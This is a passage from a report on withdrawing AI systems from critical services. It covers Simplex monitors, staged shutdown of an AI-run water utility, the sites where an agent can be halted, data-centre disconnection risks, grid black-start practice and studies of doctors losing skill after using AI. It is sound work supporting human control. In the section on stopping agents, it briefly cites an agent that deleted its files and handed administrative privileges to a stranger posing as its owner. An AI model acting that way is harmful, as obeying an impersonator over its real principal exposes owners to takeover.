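The plant would also set a target for regaining manual control, such as holding a unit stable within its limits after 30 minutes. In drills, managers would record the actual time, the errors people made and the share of staff who had taken part. In the proposal's imagined exercise on a distillation column, a junior operator realises that they have never run the column with the AI off. The 72 hours and the 30 minutes are only starting points, because no plant has published results from such a test.

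Three days is also short compared with the 19 days for which Fable was unavailable. A standard formula for reliability, which appears in University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides, shows how much the difference can matter. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it works without failure for a time t is

R(t) = e^(−λt).

A backup that fails once every 100 days on average has a 97% chance of lasting three days and an 83% chance of lasting 19 days. These figures don't account for exhaustion, which makes a small crew more likely to fail as the days pass, so a plant that passes the 72-hour test still needs a plan for relieving its staff.

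### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a method for using a complex controller that engineers do not fully trust. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set it out in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Crenshaw, 2008). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update controllers while the equipment was running. More recently they have applied it to AI.

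Simplex has three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be an AI, normally runs the equipment. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, is the backup. A monitor watches the equipment and switches to the backup while the backup can still recover control.

Sorting a list is a simple example of this idea. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and nothing is missing. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

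Physical equipment is harder to protect because a controller's mistake takes effect before anyone can check the result. The monitor has to switch while there is still time to recover. Suppose the water in a tank must stay below 100 cm, and the inlet pipe can raise it by at most 2 cm a minute. If the backup controller needs 5 minutes to take over and stop the rise, the water could rise another 10 cm in that time, so the backup must start taking over by 90 cm. If the only fallback is a crew that needs 15 minutes, the water could rise 30 cm, and they must start by 70 cm. In general, the handover level is

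h = H − rT,

where H is the limit, r is the fastest possible rise and T is the time the fallback needs.

A slow fallback therefore narrows the range in which the AI may safely run. If the AI normally works between 40 cm and the handover level, an automatic backup leaves it a range of 50 cm and a crew leaves it 30 cm. If the crew shrinks or loses practice and needs 30 minutes, the handover level drops to 40 cm and the AI has no safe range left. The AI also has no safe range if the crew still needs 15 minutes but a storm doubles the fastest possible rise to 4 cm a minute.

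Real systems need more margin. If the monitor reads the level once a minute and the sensor can be wrong by 1 cm, the automatic backup has to start by 87 cm instead of 90. If a utility also wanted a crew to take over when the automatic backup failed, and it took 5 minutes to discover the failure and the crew then needed 15, the first handover would have to start by 60 cm.

Engineers can recover some of the lost range by recalculating the margin as conditions change. On a dry day, when the water cannot rise faster than half a centimetre a minute, the automatic backup could wait until the water reaches 97.5 cm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that predict what state the equipment could enter next and use that prediction to decide when to switch. The prediction has to finish in time, which is difficult on the small computers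 in many industrial devices. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that conditions worked out in advance take little computing but can be too cautious, making the monitor switch unnecessarily.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the simple controller in Simplex only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do everything the AI did. This is a limitation when the AI is withdrawn, because a backup that closed the inlet valve would prevent an overflow while the town ran out of water. Engineers therefore have to write minimum service into the backup's task, for example by requiring it to keep the tank above 40 cm as well as below 100 cm. They also have to consider physical damage, because a backup designed for four working pumps may not recover the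 tank with two.

The method is also hard to apply where no measurement indicates danger. A hospital's operating schedule has no equivalent of 100 cm. Perez suggests delaying certain actions before they become irreversible, for example by holding a payment before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. The delay gives staff time to intervene, as the space at the top of the tank does. If staff need 15 minutes to notice and cancel a bad payment, the bank has to hold it for at least that long. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, since delay can be dangerous too.

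### How a process plant shuts down

An operator can safely cut off an AI abruptly if a backup can take over at any moment. Otherwise, the operator has to remove the AI in stages, and the best-developed model for this comes from process plants such as refineries. Halting a refinery abruptly can be dangerous because it holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, so engineers decide the order of shutdown when they design the plant.

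Engineers protect a plant with several layers of safeguards. Operators respond to an alarm first. If that fails, a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, brings the plant to a defined safe state once a measurement crosses a set limit. Relief valves and physical containment come next. Engineers commonly design the safety system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first.

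Accidents and attacks have exposed weaknesses in these layers. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensed water. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical that escaped and killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI's backup also needs to be kept separate from the AI, because an attacker who can reach both through one network can disable both.

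The comparison with infrastructure is imperfect, because a refinery can be safe while producing nothing and a water utility cannot.

### A staged shutdown for AI

Suppose a water utility uses one AI to control its valves, pumps and chlorine dosing, and has six operators on shift. Engineers begin the withdrawal by postponing software updates, new tasks and maintenance that can wait, so that if the service gets worse they can be fairly sure the withdrawal is the cause.

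The utility then limits the AI to recommending settings, and people or conventional controllers carry out every action. If they struggle, the utility finds out while it can still consult the AI. The utility should skip this step if it suspects the AI has been compromised, because a tired operator may accept harmful advice.

Next, staff take over one function at a time. Suppose the utility has six staff, and each function needs twice as many people in its first hour as it does later, because they have to work out what the AI was doing. Valves and pumps each need four people at first and two afterwards, and chlorine needs two and then one. Taking over all three at once would require ten people. Taking over valves, then pumps, then chlorine, an hour apart, never requires more than six. Starting with chlorine would require seven in the last hour. The functions that need the most people should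 therefore come first, while most of the staff are free.

The shutdown order that best suits staffing may not be the safest. If an attacker controls the AI, chlorine may be the most urgent function to take away from it, and the utility would then have to call in a seventh operator or find a simpler way to run the valves. The utility should write a separate shutdown order for that case in advance. After each step, staff check that the service still meets its minimum and look for new faults, since coupled systems can appear stable shortly before they fail.

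Once people or other systems are doing all the work, the utility revokes the AI's access by cancelling its passwords, digital keys and network connections. It then has to confirm that the AI has stopped and cancel any tasks or instructions it left. Staff should check the valves, work orders and payment system directly, because the AI's status page cannot show what is still pending in other systems.

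Confirming a shutdown includes checking that nothing else depended on the machine that was turned off. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive off, nothing maintained the pressure in the air brakes. It leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Similarly, a server that runs an AI may also run the alarms or the login system that staff need for the fallback.

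The utility also has to keep the logs, which it will need to find out what went wrong and which of the AI's decisions to reverse. Before disconnecting any servers, it should copy the logs to storage the AI cannot reach, and it should continue copying until the stop is complete.

Finally, the plan sets conditions for the AI's return. After two battery incidents in January 2013, for example, US regulators set no date in advance for the Boeing 787's return and let it fly again only once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. A utility could require that engineers find the cause, test the repair and name the person who approves the restart. At first the AI would only give advice, while staff continued to run the equipment and compared its recommendations with their own decisions. If staff can no longer tell when the AI is wrong, they may not be a reliable fallback either.

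### Six places to stop an agent

Revoking access is harder when an AI agent depends on several companies. Perez lists six sites where an operator can act, and shows what acting at each one achieves and what it leaves running.

| Site | What a halt there stops | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools | Use of the tools cut off | Other tools and completed actions | The organisation using the agent |
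| The program's server | The agent's program | The model, and the option of restarting the program elsewhere | The organisation or its cloud company |
| The model's servers | Answers to requests | The program and any tool requests in progress | Model provider |
| The processors | Computing on those chips | Effects in other systems | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The local equipment | Effects in other systems, and possibly damaged logs | Electricity company or data centre |

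The table shows why a single off switch is not enough. Suppose a hospital's agent is rescheduling appointments and has queued 200 messages to patients. If the provider stops the model, the messaging system may still send all 200. If the hospital shuts down the agent's server, the queue may survive on another company's computers. The hospital would do better to cut the agent's connection to the messaging system first, then cancel the queue, disconnect the agent from patient records and only then stop the agent. It may never need the provider to stop the model, which other hospitals could be using safely.

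Controlling AI through its processors is mostly a proposal. Researchers have suggested chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation, but export controls currently govern who can buy chips rather than whether the chips keep running.

Because different companies control the sites, Perez argues that they should agree before deployment on a plan that binds everyone whose cooperation a stop requires. Each company also needs a way to check that a stop command is genuine. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. Laws and official documents determine who may order a stop, but the companies still need working contact details.

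### Why data centres must disconnect in stages

Cutting the electricity to stop an AI in an emergency would not shut down most data centres quickly, because they switch to batteries and generators when the grid fails. It could also endanger the grid, which has to keep generation and demand in balance from second to second.

On 10 July 2024 the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand without warning. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres in Virginia dropped off at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards, investigated the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Equipment on a high-voltage line failed at about 7 p.m., and automatic controls tried several times to reconnect the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than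 a tenth of a second.

The data centres' own protection systems switched them to backup power. Many were set to stay on backup after three dips within a minute, until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that point and stayed off for hours.

The drop in demand raised frequency to 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and it took about four minutes to settle. The drop also raised voltage to 7% above its nominal level, and operators switched off equipment that was supporting it. Neither reached a dangerous level. But NERC points out that planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations rather than large customers. Power Magazine adds that generators already running at their minimum output cannot reduce it to compensate.

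The losses have since grown. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern US, a similar event removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand in February 2025, and one on 22 July 2026 removed about 3,800, the most it has ever experienced. In the 2026 event, 2,970 megawatts of data centres disconnected after a line fault, and the resulting high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by nearly 4%, and operators took nine minutes to bring generation and demand back within limits. Henry notes in *Large Load Risk* that NERC has also reviewed a case in Texas.

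The grid survived all of these accidents, but they show what a badly planned shutdown of AI could do, particularly if it removed more demand than any event so far or took place on a smaller grid. The second wave in July 2026 shows that disconnecting some data centres can push others off as well.

It is safer to stop the AI from acting first and reduce its power use afterwards. Revoking an agent's access to valves or bank accounts takes effect quickly and hardly changes the demand for electricity. The data centres can then reduce their computing gradually, at a pace agreed with the grid operator. Halting every model at once would cause the same sudden drop in demand as cutting the power, because idle processors use much less electricity. If the agreed limit were 100 megawatts a minute, winding down 3,800 megawatts would take 38 minutes. Grid operators could also spread the reductions across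 a region, so that voltage did not jump in one area.

Grid operators are only beginning to collect the information such a plan would need. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. NERC asked the companies to find out how fast each data centre can raise or lower its demand, study what would happen if many left the grid at once, and set up direct communication with them. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that such drops in demand happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react.

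Companies have to respond to the alert but do not have to carry out the actions it lists. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December 2026. PJM expects the rules on how well data centres must tolerate voltage dips to follow in 2027.

Data centres also have to return in stages. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC warned that reconnecting large amounts of demand too quickly could upset the balance again, and said grid operators should agree the pace with each large customer in advance. The pace matters even more when power companies are restarting a grid that has failed completely.

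## Grid practice: restarting a power system from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, so a power company can't just switch them back on after a total blackout. A coal-fired station has to run conveyors, crushers, fans and large water pumps before it can generate anything, and a steam-driven station may need up to a tenth of its own capacity for such equipment. That power normally comes from the grid, which has none after a blackout. A black start therefore begins with the few stations that can start without outside power. Grid companies plan for black starts, pay for them and practise them, so they are a useful model for anyone who has to keep a service going after losing an AI.

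### From one generator to a whole grid

The first step is to start a generating unit that needs no outside power. Companies often choose a hydroelectric station, which needs only enough power to open its water gates and magnetise its generator. A battery starts a small diesel generator, which supplies that power. Some gas turbines can start the same way.

The unit then sends electricity along a chosen route of lines and substations, called a cranking path, to a larger power station. A long line with almost no customers on it tends to push voltage up, so the first unit also has to hold the voltage down. Once electricity reaches the larger station, the station can run its pumps and fans and start up.

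The two stations and the customers near them now form an island, a small grid with no connection to any other. When operators connect more customers, the generators slow down and the supply frequency drops until the generators' controllers raise the output. In a national grid, hundreds of heavy spinning machines limit the drop. An island has only a few, so operators add customers in small blocks.

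Suppose an island has 200 megawatts of generators running at the European frequency of 50 hertz, with some output to spare. Their spinning parts store 800 megajoules of energy, and their controllers can raise output by 5 megawatts per second. If operators connect a block of P megawatts, the frequency falls by roughly

Δf = f₀P² / (4ER),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, E is the stored energy and R is the rate at which output can rise. A block of 10 megawatts lowers the frequency by 0.3 hertz and a block of 20 lowers it by 1.25, because doubling the block makes the drop four times as deep. A block of 30 would take the frequency down to 47.2 hertz. Spanish generators have to stay connected only down to 47.5 hertz, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), its inquiry into that year's blackout. The 30-megawatt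 block, only 15% of the running capacity, could therefore black out the island again. With 1,000 megawatts running, and five times the stored energy and rate of increase, the same block would lower the frequency by about 0.1 hertz.

A common North American rule limits each block of load to 5% of the running capacity, which would be 10 megawatts in the small island. A block chosen to meet that limit can still exceed it, because refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners all start at once after a long outage. A district that normally uses 10 megawatts might briefly draw 20.

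When two islands are both steady, operators bring their voltages and frequencies close together, wait until the two supplies are in step, and then join them. Connecting them out of step can damage generators and black out both islands. The combined island can accept larger blocks of load, so restoration speeds up. The last customers get their power back some time after the high-voltage network is live again, because local companies still have to reconnect them district by district.

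### Paying for readiness and testing it

Black-start equipment earns little on ordinary days, so somebody has to pay owners to keep it. In much of the United States, utilities recover the cost through customers' bills. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has bought the service through auctions in which owners bid an hourly price for standing by. At $70 an hour, an owner would earn about $610,000 a year even if the unit was never used.

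In North America, the reliability standard EOP-005 requires each grid company to have a written restoration plan and written agreements with the owners of its black-start units. The company must test at least every three years that each unit can start without the grid and put voltage on a line or substation. At least every five years, it must check by simulation, analysis or testing that the whole plan would work. Control-room operators train on restoration every year, while field staff with unusual duties under the plan need only two hours of training every two years.

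The interval between tests affects how long a faulty unit goes unnoticed. Suppose a unit develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and only a test reveals it. The unit is broken about 14% of the time if it is tested every three years, and about 5% if it is tested every year. Faults in an AI fallback that staff never use between drills can likewise stay hidden until the next drill.

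US regulators have generally been satisfied with this system. FERC (2016), a review by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC, examined the recovery plans of nine grid companies and the standards behind them. A later study by the same two bodies covered nine utilities and found that some had fewer black-start units than a decade earlier but still had enough, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*. However, counting units does not show how many of them would start in the conditions that cause blackouts.

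In 2021 the UK government introduced a restoration standard that requires Britain's national system operator to be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours of a shutdown, and all demand within five days. The arrangements have to be in place by 31 December 2026, according to the *Electricity System Restoration Standard* of the National Energy System Operator (NESO). ESO, which held the duty before NESO, acknowledged in its *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2024/2025* that the whole industry still had extensive work to do.

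With less than a month until the deadline, the best evidence that Britain will meet the standard is the operator's own assurance. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2026–27* states that NESO will comply in all seven regions by then, with the industry's cooperation. A related change to the Grid Code, the technical rules for companies that use the network, will miss the December date, which NESO's consultation describes as ideal but not critical for this change. NESO expects to send the final proposal to the regulator, Ofgem, in late spring 2027. Engineers can test individual stations and simulate the rest, but only a real shutdown would show whether the target can be met.

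### The Iberian restart of April 2025

Spain and Portugal had such a shutdown at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. It cut off all mainland demand in both countries, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

Spain had prepared restoration plans for seven areas, built around hydroelectric stations that could start without outside power, known as a black start. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts afterwards, while Portugal began with two black-start stations and later received help from Spain. The table follows the Spanish restart, using times from the Government of Spain and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

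| Time | Progress in Spain |
|---|---|
| 12:43 | Power arrives from France at a substation in the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | The first customers, using 31 megawatts, get electricity |
| 14:46 | All nuclear plants have outside power for their support systems |
| 15:14 | The first thermal generating unit joins |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Operators join the main islands |
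| 22:30 or 23:32 | About half of demand is back |
| 04:00 | Every substation on the transmission grid is live |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of demand is back |

The Government of Spain gives two different times for the halfway point of the restoration, in different passages. Reported progress also depends on what a company counts. By 21:00 the utility Iberdrola España had reconnected 53% of the supply points in its area, but a supply point may be a flat or a factory, so this figure may differ from the share of demand restored.

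Spain restored nearly all demand in under 19 hours, well within the five days that Britain allows. But this comparison makes black start look easier than it is, because the French connection linked the first Spanish customers to the enormous continental grid, which could absorb shocks that would have disrupted a small, isolated section of grid. Britain connects to its neighbours only by direct-current cables, and some older converters on such cables cannot feed a grid that has no power.

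The areas that had to start alone did much worse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report by a European expert panel, lists failed restart attempts in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, all of which had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. The Government of Spain says hydroelectric stations created islands in Galicia and Asturias-Cantabria. Both accounts can be true if some islands formed and then collapsed, or if a second attempt succeeded. Even the southern island, which had Moroccan support, lost its connection at 14:34 and had to start again.

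In Portugal, the two black-start stations were Castelo de Bode and Tapada do Outeiro. Operators formed islands around them and gradually added small loads, according to the research institute INESC TEC. The first station did not start successfully until 16:11 Spanish time, more than three and a half hours after the blackout, and the second started at 17:26. Power from Spain reached Portugal at 18:36. The Portuguese government has since decided to keep Tapada do Outeiro's black-start capability until at least 2030 and to add it at two or more other sites.

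It is harder to establish which Spanish stations failed, because the public version of the government's report leaves out plant names. The government asked 67 companies for permission to publish their data, and only one gave it without conditions. Power Magazine gives the panel's reasons for the delays. Some black-start units were difficult to start. Telephone and radio systems failed at local network companies and power stations, although the national operators' own systems kept working. Islands became unstable because operators could not see or control much of the solar and wind power inside them. For instance, when they reconnected a district with many rooftop panels, they could not be sure whether it would take power from the island or add to it.

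The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, joint training for all the companies involved, and voice communications that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. It also called for rules on when solar generators may reconnect. Europe already had restoration plans, so these recommendations are mostly about whether the plans would work.

The blackout also showed a limit to what people can take over. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, explains that Spain had equipment for lowering voltage but relied on staff to switch it on. About 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32. The voltage then rose so quickly that staff had no time to connect the rest, and the whole grid failed within about 90 seconds. People could restart the grid because they could choose the pace, pausing after each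 block of customers, but they could not have prevented the collapse by hand. If an AI ever does work that is too fast for people, its fallback has to be another automatic system.

The black start also did not keep essential services running in the meantime. Hospitals stayed mostly open because they had their own generators. In Portugal, a woman who depended on a ventilator at home reportedly died when its battery ran out. However good the restoration plan, a city that plans for minimum service therefore needs local power supplies for the hours before restoration reaches it.

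### Texas and Plum Island

Texas came close to needing a black start in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power stations and gas supplies while demand for heating rose sharply. In the early hours of 15 February, the grid's frequency fell so low that many of the remaining generators would have disconnected within another four minutes and 37 seconds. ERCOT stopped the decline by ordering utilities to cut off customers. At the worst point, the cuts reached 20,000 megawatts of demand.

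A restart might have gone badly. Nine of ERCOT's 13 main black-start units were out of service at some point during the freeze because of frozen equipment or a lack of fuel. ERCOT had contracts with the owners, but the cold that put the grid at risk also disabled units needed to restart it. A test on a mild day would not have exposed this common-mode failure.

After a cyberattack, the attacker can also interfere with the restart. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began studying this case in 2016 through a programme called RADICS. DARPA built a small, isolated power grid with real substations and control equipment on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island. In an exercise there in November 2018, utility crews and researchers had to restart the grid from a blackout and keep power flowing to a building that stood in for a critical site, while a team playing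 the attackers tried to stop them.

The crews could not assume that their screens were accurate, because an attacker inside the control system can make a dead line look live. The researchers therefore tested sensors that measured the electricity separately from the normal controls, an emergency communications network, and software for finding malicious code. The exercises were designed to develop such tools, so they don't show how often a real restart under attack would succeed. But they suggest that a utility removing a compromised AI needs at least some measurements that never pass through the AI.

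### Restoring a grid without its control computers

Control rooms normally depend on two software systems. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) collects readings from substations and lets operators open and close switches remotely. An energy management system analyses those readings and warns operators of problems. FERC (2017), a review by US regulators, examined what would happen if a grid company lost one or both systems during a blackout. It is the closest precedent for restoring a grid without AI because it covers operators taking over from computers they use every day.

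The reviewers visited eight grid companies and went through their restoration plans step by step. All eight expected that they could carry out their plans without the computers, but more slowly and with more people.

Several essential steps do not need the computers. Black-start units can start without them. Staff at the power stations control the frequency, so the control room can telephone them for the reading. One generator in each island holds the frequency steady. If its digital controls fail, another generator can take over, or operators can build up a different island. Trained technicians join islands on site at the substations.

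Other work would become much harder without SCADA, which lets one operator read voltages across a region and open a switch many miles away. The company would have to send somebody to the substation to do either. To add a block of customers, staff in the control room, the power station and several substations would have to coordinate by voice, reading out measurements as conditions change.

The companies had worked out much of the detail. Some would send line workers and construction crews to read meters once the specialists had finished switching and moved on. Control-room staff would mark live lines on paper diagrams with coloured pens, or use pins to show which switches were closed. They would track spare generation in each island in spreadsheets, and the reviewers suggested keeping a laminated paper version in case the ordinary computers failed too. Control-room staff at one company would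 write each reading next to the matching step in the printed plan. They also had conversion tables, because substation meters usually show amperes and control rooms work in megawatts.

The weak points were often mundane. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but every company thought that a full restoration could take more than a day even with its computers working, so some had installed generators at the substations they needed most. Those generators need fuel, and one company pointed out that a truck can't deliver it if the pump that fills the truck has no power, or if the truck is parked behind an electric garage door. Many substations had a cot or two but no food, water or toilet for a long stay. Traffic might keep crews from reaching the substations, so one company had arranged for helicopters.

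Voice communication mattered most because it would replace the data that SCADA normally carries. The companies expected mobile networks to be overloaded and worried that satellite phones would be slow and short of capacity. All the companies concerned owned the radio systems they would use to reach field crews. Spain's experience eight years later supports their caution.

Programs that estimate the state of the grid and test what would happen if a line failed are of little use while most of the grid is dead, but they become important once operators start joining large islands. In case these programs were unavailable, one company planned to develop a separate computer model that staff could update by hand every few hours. Companies might also keep the islands separate until the normal tools returned. They would consider doing the same if a cyberattack had caused the problem and nobody knew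 whether the attacker still had access, because a second failure would then black out one island instead of the whole region.

These findings are encouraging, but they rest mainly on the companies' own expectations. The reviewers chose eight companies they considered competent, partly for their experience of storms and earlier blackouts, and all eight volunteered. A few had held exercises that combined a blackout with the loss of the control computers, but most had practised each problem only separately. The companies that ran combined exercises found things to improve, including the forms for recording meter readings and the arrangements for protecting crews at remote sites. The review is also nine years old and did not measure how many of the people in those plans would still be available today.

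Removing only an AI should usually be easier than the case the reviewers studied. Operators who lose an AI that forecasts demand or recommends switching still have their screens and remote controls. The cases become similar if an attacker has used the AI to reach the control system, because the company may then have to disconnect both. A company could face the same problem if it buys a control system with built-in AI that it cannot turn off separately.

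### AI in restoration

AI seems to have played little part in restarting whole grids so far. The Spanish government's timeline lists no step that an AI carried out, and the tools that US regulators found in 2017 were mostly paper, spreadsheets and conventional software. AI is more common for handling local faults, as in Entergy Louisiana's automatic rerouting. Researchers have also trained models in simulation to choose the order for restoring lines and customers.

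Simulation is necessary because total blackouts are rare. In April 2025, Red Eléctrica could not say exactly how long recovery would take because the Spanish system had never fallen to zero before, according to a statement from the prime minister's office, *Pedro Sánchez announces that "almost 50% of the national electricity supply* (La Moncloa, 2025). A model trained on the grid's history would have had no real restart to learn from. It might still help by comparing possible restart routes faster than engineers can, but operators would need a route they could follow without it in case the blackout also cut off the model's data centre.

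AI can also complicate a restart from the customers' side. Suppose software manages 50,000 home batteries, and each begins charging at 5 kilowatts when its power returns. Together they would draw 250 megawatts, more than the island in the earlier example could generate. Even a tenth of them would draw 25 megawatts, which is too much to add at once. The batteries need a simple rule, stored on the devices, to wait after an outage and then charge at staggered times.

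### Applying black-start practice to an AI withdrawal

The most useful idea to copy is the self-starting unit. Every fallback should have a first step that works without the AI and without anything else that may have failed along with it. For a hospital, that could be a printed list of patients and medicines that staff replace every few hours. A list stored only on a server that needs the AI company's login service could become unavailable along with the AI, just as a coal plant that needs grid power to start can't restart during a blackout.

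The later steps should be ordered by what each one needs. Spain supplied its nuclear plants' safety equipment before most homes, and it added customers only as fast as generation could support them. A water utility taking over from an AI could likewise secure its treatment works first, then the pumps that supply hospitals, then one district at a time, moving on only when the crew had the previous district under control. The size of each step would depend on how many people were available, just as the amount of load a grid operator can reconnect at once depends on the generators already running.

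Payment for fallback capacity has to be tied to testing. Texas had paid for units that did not run, and several Spanish areas had plans that failed on the first attempt. A regulator that paid a utility to keep manual crews could require a test each year, sometimes in bad weather, and recover the money if the crews could not reach minimum service. The tests should include suppliers and neighbouring companies, because the Iberian restart was delayed by communication between organisations as well as inside power stations.

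Withdrawing an AI is harder than restarting a grid, partly because people may argue for days about whether the AI is dangerous enough to remove, whereas a blackout is obvious. A grid restart also begins after service has been lost, so each successful step improves things, but an AI withdrawal usually begins while customers still have a working service, which a mistake can make worse.

The largest difference is how long the fallback has to last, because an AI that turns out to be unsafe may never return to service. A black start brings back the same power stations, lines and computers that worked the day before. In the scenario covered by the 2017 review, technicians would have been repairing the control system while crews ran the grid without it. In NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), utilities named one approach to losing their control systems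 after a spare tyre, which is meant for temporary use.

Suppose a company without its usual controls needs one person at each of 60 substations day and night. Working 12-hour shifts, 120 people can do this for two days. To continue for months on a 42-hour week, the company needs four people per post, or 240 in all, and others to do the jobs they left. A withdrawal plan therefore needs a date by which permanent staff or conventional software will relieve the emergency crews, and the company has to know before it starts that it can meet that date.

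## Experiments: what people can still do when automation is removed

Any plan for running a service without its AI depends on enough people still being able to do the work. Researchers test whether people can by letting them use automation, taking it away and measuring how they perform. The best-known test involving AI took place in Polish clinics, where experienced doctors seemed to get worse at finding bowel growths within about three months.

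### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres installed AI that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. They were taking part in a trial, so the AI ran only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after.

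Before installation, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives the second figure as 22.1%, but the counts in the published study confirm 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

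The relative fall is 21%, the figure Park and colleagues used in their model of skill loss. It refers to how often doctors found at least one adenoma. The average number of adenomas found per procedure also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, hardly changed.

### Other explanations for the fall

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed between the two periods could also explain the result. Poland suspended its national bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical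 AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not adjust for it.

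Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, saw its rate fall by 12 percentage points. About two thirds of the overall fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men started at 25.2% and also ended at 22.4%.

Loss of skill alone does not easily explain the results with AI. In the second period, doctors using the AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of procedures, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials had found that such AI raises detection by about 8 points, so it should have made up for a 6-point drop caused by loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because their unaided doctors had also been using AI and may have lost skill. But busier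 clinics or different patients would also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

A stronger study would have included centres that had no AI during the same winter. If detection had fallen there too, the AI could not have been the main cause. In one of the letters the journal published about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors with a reliable AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

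### Later colonoscopy studies

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. It counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

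| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement, but that gain almost disappears after adjustment for differences between patients.

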